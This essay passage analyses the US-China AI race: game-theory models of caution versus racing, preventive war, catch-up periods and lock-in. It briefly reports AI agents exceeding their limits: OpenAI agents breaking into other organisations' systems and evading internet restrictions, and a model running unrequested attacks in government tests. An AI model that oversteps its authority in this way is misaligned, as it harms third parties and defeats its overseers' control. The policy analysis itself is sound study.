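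When first place is worth 60, the left side is only 8. A country with a cautious rival now does better by being cautious too (40) than by racing (38), so mutual caution is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too. If the rival is racing, its haste has already exposed both countries to disaster, and a country that holds back only makes itself more likely to lose. Each government therefore has reason to be cautious only if it believes the other will be.

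In this example, the change comes when first place is worth 70. Raising the value of second place has the same effect. If first place stays at 100 but second place is worth more than 50, caution becomes possible because a country loses less by coming second.

### Repeated choices

Governments will make many decisions before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them succeeds. In the meantime, both earn ordinary returns from AI. The countries can now punish cheating by agreeing that if either one races, both will race from then on.

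Suppose that in each round without AGI, a country earns 5 if both are cautious, 3 if both race and 6 if it races alone. First place is still worth 100, which ruled out caution in the single-round game. With repeated rounds, mutual caution can last if AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is nine in ten, caution collapses, because a country that breaks it by racing will probably have won before the other can punish it. Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI seems close, which is also when cooperation would be most useful. The threat of punishment also depends on each country noticing when the other speeds up.

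If the countries fix their strategies at the start and can't punish each other, the ordinary returns they earn before the race ends matter more. When the prize for first place is large enough to create a prisoner's dilemma, caution lasts only if a country earns more from it in the meantime than it would by racing alone. That seems unlikely, since a country that races alone will usually have better products to sell.

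Root is more pessimistic about the effect of repeated rounds. In his basic game, the two economies grow most if the countries cooperate, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. He then adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse.

Abraham and colleagues admit that the countries in their model are unrealistically alike, with the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the danger. If those beliefs differ, one optimistic government can start a race. Suppose first place is worth 100, American leaders think the shared cost is 20, and Chinese leaders think it is 5. China races because its expected gain of 16 exceeds the cost of 5. The United States would have preferred mutual caution but races in response.

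The assumption of a single winner matters even more for parity. If two countries reached AGI a few weeks apart and both kept most of the benefits, A and B would be nearly equal and there would be little reason to race. The shared cost is also the same whether one country races or both do, although two hurried projects are presumably more dangerous than one.

### Closeness and the size of the prize

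These two models seem to support different policies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is least safe when the competitors are level. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, the countries are always level, yet they can be careful if the prize is small enough. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues vary the lead, while Abraham and colleagues vary the prize.

The two results are consistent because a big enough lead can make both countries prefer caution even if the prize is large. In the RAND example with first place worth 100, suppose one country is so far ahead that racing would raise its chance of winning only from 90 to 95 percent. It would gain 0.05 × 80 = 4, less than the 10 it would lose by racing, so it would choose to be careful. If racing also raised the laggard's chance by only five percentage points, the laggard would make the same choice.

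In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who is ahead by only 0.05 chooses a safety level of 0.05, or almost no precautions, if losing is as bad as a disaster. If losing is only a tenth as bad, the level rises to 0.5, and if losing is a twentieth as bad, the leader takes every precaution. A close race reduces safety when the winner takes all, and parity makes a race safer only if it also reduces how much there is to gain by winning.

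Parity might make winning the race less valuable if each country could copy the other's advances quickly, or could rely on its nuclear weapons to stop the winner from dictating terms. Staying level only until just before a decisive breakthrough would not help, because neither country would have a lead and the prize for winning would still be as large as possible.

*Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that, under most of the assumptions it covers, a race is at least as dangerous, and often more so, when a small edge makes victory more likely. In another model, *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), every player ends up with the same level of safety restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others do. This can happen even when all of them value winning far less than avoiding disaster. An American government that cared more about safety than China's would not necessarily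 behave more safely in a close race.

Leaders' beliefs about the prize affect their choices as much as its real size does. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". A president who believes this will find it very hard to slow down in a close race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei, too, asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. If Amodei is exaggerating the danger, he is weakening the case for the caution he wants.

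### When it is safer for the laggard to catch up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a result more favorable to parity. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

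A laggard that is far behind, or could accept losing, does not take great risks to win, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. Britain, for example, would hardly take great risks to beat the United States to a new weapon. But a bitter enemy that is only somewhat behind may be able to win only by neglecting safety. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because it can compete without taking that risk. Armstrong and colleagues' formula leaves out this danger because the leader always wins in their model, so a desperate laggard never deploys anything.

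This is the best formal argument for parity on safety grounds. A large American lead or parity might be safe, but a small American lead could be worse than either if Chinese leaders thought losing would be intolerable. Stafford and colleagues point out that the leader also has a reason to deploy a risky system early, before the laggard can deploy something worse. The argument depends on its account of China, though, and Rendall and colleagues saw little sign that China was racing for superintelligence. The model also doesn't show how many months count as "somewhat behind".

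They also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose the most powerful version of a system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and both states consider that too high, so they use a weaker version with a 5 percent chance. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version to 15 percent. If the states now think it is worth using and switch to it, the chance of a disaster triples. If the researchers had cut the powerful version's risk to 3 percent, everyone would have been safer.

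This is less of a problem between bitter enemies. They may already be using the most dangerous version, so any improvement reduces the risk. Between milder rivals, an improvement has to be larger before it does more good than harm. Rendall and colleagues' advice to share safety research is still sensible, but two countries that have been holding back a dangerous system need to be careful about declaring it safe enough.

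### Whether level rivals should race less

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), published on the website Lawfare, draws the opposite conclusion, that a closer race gives the United States more reason to cooperate. It imagines a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent is at the beginning, but if both are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib think the United States had reason to race less after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that seemed to match some of the best American ones, because the United States had become more likely to lose. Many Americans instead wanted to race harder.

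Their conclusion depends on the runners being able to cancel the race. They concede that if the runners can only win or lose, both should "run like mad". A government that fears losing but cannot rely on an agreement therefore has a reason to speed up, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

They also argue that racing hard makes most sense for a country that is already ahead. If an AI 5 percent better than the rival's brings 5 percent more of world output, and one 10 percent better brings 20 percent, the early steps away from a tie are worth the least. The rival can also cancel them out by investing as much. This holds for each step taken alone, but a government that looks ahead will value the early steps because they lead to the later ones, and will worry that its rival is thinking the same way.

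To make cancelling possible, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. It would give both countries the most powerful systems at about the same time. In the RAND model this would make A and B equal, so a country would gain nothing by racing. But the laboratory would have to stay ahead of every private company in both countries, and they do not explain how either government would keep its companies behind it. Still, they are right that an agreement between evenly matched rivals needs to guarantee that coming second is nearly as good as coming first.

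### How much time the American lead could buy

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind. If they kept going at a constant speed, the United States could delay its own development by at most that much without losing its lead. Stopping for six and a half months or working at half speed for thirteen would use up the lead. Even the shorter delay Amodei has in mind, one year, is nearly twice as long as the lead.

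Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a year or two would not be enough either. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. He wants developers to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume, slowly, only if negotiations fail. If he is right, the safety argument for a lead is much weaker, because neither parity nor a lead of several months would give researchers enough time.

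But China's speed may depend on America's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from leaked secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies released fewer models or released them later, China would have less to copy and would slow down too. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

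Holding finished models back from release would probably preserve the lead even better, but it would do less for safety because companies would keep building more capable systems and using them internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a later release date would not have prevented the break-in.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) thinks the important American lead is in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, so it could slow to little more than half its full speed and still keep up. He also thinks slowing down may sacrifice little, since accidents also cause delays, and a lead is of little use if spies can steal it overnight.

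If American laboratories really do research nearly twice as fast, though, the gap should be growing quickly, and it isn't. The obvious explanation is that Chinese laboratories are copying American work. Copying also makes rough parity look safer than Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests, because a rival that keeps up by following may be unable to overtake a leader that slows down. A rival with enough chips and ideas of its own could overtake it. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which this can happen. In that model, the danger ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut.

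### What leaders have done with their leads

A country with time to spare may still not use it for safety, and the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues write that physicists continued to worry until the first test in July 1945. Germany, whose bomb programme the Americans had feared, had surrendered by then, but the United States was still at war with Japan and went ahead with the test.

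OpenAI provides the clearest cases from 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

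These decisions show that a leading company can pause even with competitors close behind, but they are weak evidence that a lead produces caution. Parrack calls the pauses "forced", and they followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computers. He reports that OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. Two weeks is only about a thirteenth of a six-month lead. A company level with its Chinese rivals might well have paused for as long after the same incidents.

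Anthropic's policy changes were more deliberate. In September it promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and by November it had begun working with them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has at many points sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though outsiders cannot easily check how much it gave up. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. To gain a lead it can later give up, a company must first push AI forward, and its rivals then try to catch up.

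The November essay also proposes laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself, so Amodei evidently doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He has good reason for doubt, because companies make most of the decisions, and a national lead over China doesn't protect them from one another. OpenAI's closest competitor is usually another American company, which could take OpenAI's customers during a pause even if every Chinese developer were a year behind.

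American companies would have to slow down together to use the national lead for safety. Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need the government's help. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would endanger the American lead.

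## What a sudden jump in capability does to a balance

Rough parity between two countries can end within weeks if one makes an advance that the other can't quickly match. New missiles usually took years to develop, but AI companies release stronger models every few months, and they know what a new model can do before anyone else. A large enough jump could lead the country that falls behind to attack while it still has a chance of winning.

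### Steady averages and sudden gains

On broad measures, AI has improved quickly but at a fairly regular pace. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best model scored 150 in August 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). That is about 16 points a year, close to the 15 that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports for the period after April 2024. Extending that earlier trend from GPT-5 would have predicted Astra's score to within about a point.

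Scores on individual tests have moved much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.50 percent when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Another model reached 30 percent in July, and Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on comparable terms, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At 15 points a year, Epoch's index would have risen only about 7 points in that time.

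Hacking has more military value than puzzle games. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reported results above the earlier trend. It later tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. These figures reflect willingness to exceed instructions as well as capability.

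A smooth average can hide jumps like these because different skills improve at different times. If an index averages ten skills, and one skill goes from useless to excellent each month, the index rises by the same amount every month. If the seventh skill is breaking into military networks, an analyst who follows only the index sees nothing unusual in the seventh month.

Steady progress can also suddenly change what a system can finish. If a plan needs a hundred independent steps to succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 97 percent to 99.9 percent raises the plan's chance of working from about 5 percent to about 90 percent. Fearon's point that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike would still apply.

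None of this proves a militarily decisive jump will happen. Delaney thinks a large breakthrough in methods might catch China off guard, but would be surprising given how steady progress has been. The steady trends are mostly averages, though, so they are weaker evidence about any one military skill than about AI as a whole.

A jump may also be hard to see from outside. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and the same model scored 99.9 percent that day with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing the information the model works with. A country could make a similar gain in a military task without building a data centre or starting a training run that foreign spies might notice.

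### Why a rising rival cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that knew how a war would probably end could both do better by agreeing on a similar division without fighting. In 1995 Fearon asked why states fight anyway. Part of his answer was that governments hide their strength and bluff about it, which is the difficulty in Reed's model. The other part was the commitment problem, which can lead to war even between two states that want to avoid one. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know it would be worthless.

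Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this as a failed attempt to secure peace through concessions. The side that is weaker for now has to promise its stronger opponent concessions that will continue after their positions have changed. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the newly strong side is certain to want to stop making them. Its opponent foresees this and uses its strength before losing it.

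In a simplified version of the argument, two countries divide something worth 1 each year, such as influence over the western Pacific. Each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the year before, so having all of it forever is worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything for good, but the war leaves each side 0.2 worse off every year. A country with an even chance of winning can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a year from war, or 3 in total.

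Now suppose the rival's AI is about to improve, and the country's chance of winning a war will fall to 45 percent next year. This year the rival can hand over at most everything, which is worth 1. From next year it has to concede only enough to make war unattractive, which is (0.45 − 0.2) × 10 = 2.5, or 2.25 in today's terms. Peace is therefore worth at least 3.25 to the country, which is more than it would get from war, so it waits.

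If the country's chance of winning will fall to 25 percent, the later concessions only have to be worth 0.5, or 0.45 today. Peace could then be worth as little as 1.45, so the country attacks. The war leaves each side with 3. They had 10 to share, and both would have preferred a division of, say, 6 and 4. The rival would gladly promise the country the 4, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

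The speed of the change matters more than its size. In this example, the country attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 42 percent within a year. If the chance instead falls by five points a year for five years, it also ends at 25 percent, but the rival can offer enough each year to keep the peace.

A country at parity has more reason to attack than one that is already weaker, because it has more to lose from the shift and better odds if it fights now. A country that already had only a 25 percent chance of winning would expect 0.5 from war, less than the 1 its rival could offer this year alone, so it would never attack.

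Higher war costs do help. The table gives the country's payoff from attacking now and the least it can expect from waiting, assuming the rival concedes everything this year. In the last three rows, the rival's jump leaves the country no chance of winning next year, so it will have to submit.

| Yearly cost of war to each side | Chance of winning next year | Yearly value of being subjugated | Attack now | Wait |
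|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0 | 3 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | none | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | none | −1 | −6 | −8 |
| 1.0 | none | −1 | −10 | −8 |

If war lowers an evenly matched country's payoff by 0.6 a year, it does better to wait even when it faces total defeat, because it can submit and get nothing instead of fighting and losing more. But its leaders may think subjugation would be worse than getting nothing. If they think it would be as bad as having everything would be good, they attack unless war lowers the payoff by more than 0.8 a year.

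The possibility of a sudden jump in AI capability is a better argument for relying on secure nuclear forces to prevent war than for relying on equal AI. Two countries with equally good models could still fight over a jump, but they would have a strong reason to wait if each could destroy the other. That reason would be weaker if the jump were about to make one side's nuclear forces useless.

Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks, like the ones Schelling feared, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Advanced chips are a clear example of such things. If the United States concedes a million of them, China may be in a stronger position in the next year's negotiation, whereas conceding a shipment of soybeans would change little. Taiwan's chip factories make a compromise over the island harder for the same reason.

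In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this explanation of war is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, the winner takes everything for good, but a strike on American data centres would settle much less. If American companies rebuilt them within a year, China would face the same shift in power again, and an angrier opponent. A preventive attack makes sense only if it causes a long delay or the attacker can catch up during a short one.

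### Attacks on suspicion

The example also assumes that the country knows the jump is coming, but in practice the evidence would be ambiguous. In *An Economic Theory of War* (2018), Monteiro and Debs call large, rapid shifts in power from economic causes "exceedingly rare". They argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most rapid shifts come from decisions to arm, which a rival can sometimes see and deter.

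If a state's rival can see it arming, the threat of attack should stop it without a war. If the rival cannot see it, the state may try to finish the weapon in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without proof. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as their example, since Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. They also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming.

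In the earlier example, a country might attack on little evidence. Suppose war costs 0.2 a year and the country is unsure whether its rival is about to jump. If there is no jump, the balance stays even and peace is worth at least 3.7. If there is one, the country's chance of winning falls to 25 percent and peace may be worth only 1.45. The country attacks if it thinks a jump is more than about 31 percent likely. A government that thought a jump was 40 percent likely would therefore attack, even though more often than not no jump would have come.

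A sudden jump in AI capability could be hard to detect. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the building looks the same whether the company inside has made a breakthrough or is serving customers. MAIM, the sabotage threat that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose, has the same difficulty. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. The possibility of a jump can therefore endanger a balance even if no jump occurs.

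### How likely a preventive attack is

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who wants to race to superintelligence has to assume that it would arrive suddenly and that it would defeat nuclear deterrence. If military capability improved gradually, other states could keep up, and they would have time to interfere if they saw they were losing. But if both assumptions are true, a rival that understands them has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished.

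They see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Good security does not solve the problem either. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

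AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) presents a shorter version of the argument. Chinese planners who thought the United States was on track to build superintelligence would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. They might expect cyberattacks or a limited strike to do enough damage without starting a nuclear war. This leaves out milder options, such as stealing or copying the research, offering to negotiate, or spending more on hiding China's nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman discuss theft themselves, so they would presumably accept that an attack is not China's only choice.

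They cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. War games are useful for finding out what players might try, but these players knew that superintelligence was coming, and none of them would lose a city. Real leaders would have to be convinced it was coming before they took such a risk.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Their framework, which the AI research newsletter Import AI quotes from the version published by RAND, has four main variables that leaders would consider: how power was likely to shift, how well a preventive attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether they thought conflict with the rival was inevitable anyway. *Will competition over advanced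 AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes instead that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

Burdette and Demelash disagree with Katzke and Futerman less than it seems. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. Katzke and Futerman start by assuming nearly the same beliefs and ask what rational governments would do if they held them, while Burdette and Demelash also have to consider that most governments may not. Import AI points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack.

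History mostly supports the lower estimate. The United States let the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly, and in the early 1960s it considered attacking China's nuclear programme but didn't. The nuclear sites that states have bombed, such as Iraq's in 1981, Syria's in 2007 and Iran's in 2025, belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already fighting the United States. None of these cases involved a technology that leaders expected to give its owner permanent control over everyone else, so they are only a rough guide to what a decisive jump might provoke.

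Burdette and Demelash also think an attack is more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of their paper, repeats this conclusion. The country that had jumped ahead would then be attacking the one catching up. The simplified model may help explain why. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning a war now and will have only 50 percent after its rival catches up. If war costs 0.6 a year, attacking is worth 3 to the leader, while waiting may be worth only 1. The same cost was high enough to restrain an evenly matched country facing total defeat, but it is too low to restrain a country this far ahead.

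This result is uncomfortable for the policy of parity, because once a jump has broken the balance, the return to parity may be more dangerous than the jump was. The leader would be giving up a large advantage that it could still use. The American nuclear monopoly ended peacefully, but the United States had too few bombs at the time to be confident of a quick victory. A country with a decisive lead in AI might be more confident of winning quickly.

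### Agreeing not to jump

Katzke and Futerman propose preventing the jump. They describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same.

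That threshold is low because they assume winning is worth very little. The winner might provoke a war, lose control of its superintelligence, or give a few officials so much power that its own democracy fails. They also argue that a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which would leave engineers the least time to learn how to control the system. But a government that expected to avoid these dangers might value winning alone at 9. It would then hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If it valued winning at more than 10, it would race whatever the rival did.

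One of their own examples shows how a government could decide to build superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as an uncontrolled one, they will build it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent, so it depends on how well each country can check what the other is doing.

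### Promises about the use of a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what the United States could do if it was going to get far ahead anyway. They say it should convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival as states, even if AI made it easy to do so. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest, since a war with China would do the United States great harm even if it won.

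A government with aggressive plans can still promise restraint, so rivals have more reason to trust costly signals, meaning actions that such a government would be unwilling to take. Two problems make these signals less reliable. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may seem trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may find dominance more attractive once it is within reach.

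Some gestures of goodwill work badly as signals. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a war, and dominating the world would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. If the government had to give up 30 as a gesture of goodwill to avoid a Chinese attack, an aggressive government would do it, because it would still come out 20 ahead after seizing control. A restrained government would refuse, because it would lose less by fighting, so making the gesture would be evidence of bad intentions. China would learn nothing from a smaller gesture of 10, since both kinds of government would make it. Spreading the sacrifice over many years does not help, because the government makes it whether or not it keeps its word.

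A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle. In the example, a penalty of more than 50 would restrain even an aggressive government. Voters and other countries usually impose such penalties on political leaders, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them.

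Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States place something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if it breaks the promise. Money is a poor choice because an AI-rich country would miss it less, and because the United States could wait to get it back before attacking. They prefer AI chips housed in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

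They also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make an attack impossible instead of merely deterring it. The United States might build AI that could not design decisive weapons, or that always refused to. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, and even a system that seemed harmless could make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same restriction. An AI that protected its restrictions this strongly would be hard to correct if its makers had chosen them badly, which would add to the danger of losing control.

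Weapons that could fire only in response to an attack raise a similar difficulty. They would need some way to recognise an attack, and a government that wanted to strike first could try to fake one.

Some of their proposals are more ordinary. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could demand a larger role in decisions about war. But one bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week, so it might not apply to an AI-enabled first strike, which could be over in hours and involve no soldiers. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting to China that such weapons were close.

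Patell and Guest admit that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, but they expect rivals to be much less sure. Suppose Chinese leaders think it 70 percent likely that such an advantage is possible, 70 percent likely that the United States will gain it if it is, and 70 percent likely that it would then use it against China. Together, these make the threat about 34 percent likely. If American restraint lowered only the last figure, to 60 percent, the threat would fall to about 29 percent. In the earlier example, where a country attacked when the threat was 31 percent likely, that drop would be enough to prevent an attack.

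The real threshold is unknown, but modest measures are more useful than they look if a rival is undecided. They are much less useful just after a jump, when the rival has good evidence that the advantage is real and only wants to know what the United States will do with it. Amodei's hope that a democratic lead might become an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, would not help reassure it. Katzke and Futerman quote the phrase as a reason for Chinese and Russian alarm.

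### Giving the other side time to catch up

China Books Review's *Before parity* proposed a different remedy in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software security flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected institutions so that they could begin fixing the flaws. The essay suggests that the United States and China agree to make this kind of delay a rule. When a new model crosses a defined threshold well above the existing best, its makers would observe a "defensive catch-up period" while others repaired their defences. China would promise the same if one of its models moved ahead.

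The essay recommends that the United States pursue "restrained advantage" rather than accept parity now. It predicts that stricter chip controls will delay China, and it makes closer cooperation conditional on changes in Chinese hacking. But it assumes that China will eventually catch up, and it says serious talks on controlling AI probably won't be possible until China has comparable capabilities. It also says China has more incentive for sabotage the further behind it believes it is.

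A catch-up period would work by slowing the shift in power. In the simplified model, a fall from 50 to 25 percent in one year led to war, while the same fall over five years did not. If Chinese companies could fix their most serious security flaws before anyone used Mythos to exploit them, the jump would change the balance less. The essay proposes giving important Chinese firms tightly limited access to Mythos, with Anthropic's engineers running the tests. China would also benefit as the makers of globally used software released fixes.

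This suits software flaws because defenders can often fix them in weeks and the same tool can be used for attack and defence. Even so, American intelligence agencies would lose flaws they might want to exploit, and Chinese firms might not want American engineers reading their code. The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold before they knew which skill would suddenly improve next. A test of general ability could miss a model that was ordinary in most respects but excellent at tracking submarines.

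A few months would not be enough for China to catch up in physical weapons. Designing and building quieter submarines might take ten or twenty years, and few American presidents would leave a new detection system unused for that long. Measures that Frelinger and Mueller and Mazarr favour, such as spare capacity and stronger defences, could partly replace a catch-up period if countries adopted them before a jump, because each advance would then do less damage.

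The commitment problem also applies to the promise to wait. A leader with a decisive new capability might gain more by using it during the catch-up period than it would lose by breaking the agreement. Anthropic's chief executive expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. If he was right, a promise to wait was fairly easy to make, because the advantage would soon be gone and there was little to gain from breaking the promise. Such a promise would be much harder to believe if the lead could keep growing.

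## Whether a lead in AI can become permanent

Lock-in means an early advantage becomes permanent because the leader can stop others from catching up. In AI it would take four steps. A country would need better models than its rivals, and those models would have to speed up its research enough to widen the gap. It would then have to turn better AI into military or economic power, and use that power to keep every rival behind. If each step had a 50 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance of lock-in would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent for each step, it would be about 41 percent. Nobody has good estimates of these odds, and the steps are connected, since very fast research would make the last two easier.

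### A fixed lag and a widening gap

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones. If China always reached each American level of capability exactly six months later, the size of the American lead in capability at any moment would depend on how fast AI was improving.

If AI capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead of China has AI 1.4 times as capable as China's. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 2.8. If it doubles every month, six months is six doublings, so the ratio is 64, even though China is still only six months behind. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post about countries that adopt AI late, compares this to cyclists riding downhill. They stay the same number of seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as they all speed up.

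The gap grows differently if progress keeps accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) covers a case in which a system twice as capable improves four times as fast. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time remaining before some limiting date. If the leader is six months ahead, then one month before that date its rival is where the leader was with seven months to go, so the leader is seven times as capable.

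| Leader's time remaining | Rival's time remaining | How many times ahead the leader is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 months | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 3 |
| 1 month | 7 months | 7 |
| 1 week | 27 weeks | 27 |

Taken literally, the formula makes capability infinite on the limiting date. Hardly anyone expects that, and Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that even approaching it is harder than many economic models imply. He focuses on the generation time, which is how long one improvement in AI takes to produce the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every doubling takes at least a month, for example because a new model needs that long to train, capability can grow very fast but never becomes infinite.

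Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up as AI takes over research from people, continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then level off near some ceiling. If the doubling time fell from a year to a month, a rival six months behind would go from trailing by a factor of 1.4 to trailing by a factor of 64. The gap would stay at 64 until the leader reached the ceiling. Three months later it would be down to a factor of eight, and after six months the two would be level.

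If AI capabilities have a ceiling that both countries can reach, the lead is temporary unless the leader uses its time ahead to hold its rival back. Ord warns that intelligence explosions need not all end at the same level, since where one stalls may depend on the limits of the AI that starts it. The rival might then get stuck below or above the leader's level.

The same arithmetic is a problem for supporters of parity, because a lag that counts as rough parity today might not count as parity during an intelligence explosion. If capability doubled every month, a country would have to stay within about 18 days of the leader to keep the leader's capability below 1.5 times its own.

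### Why 64 times the capability is not 64 times the power

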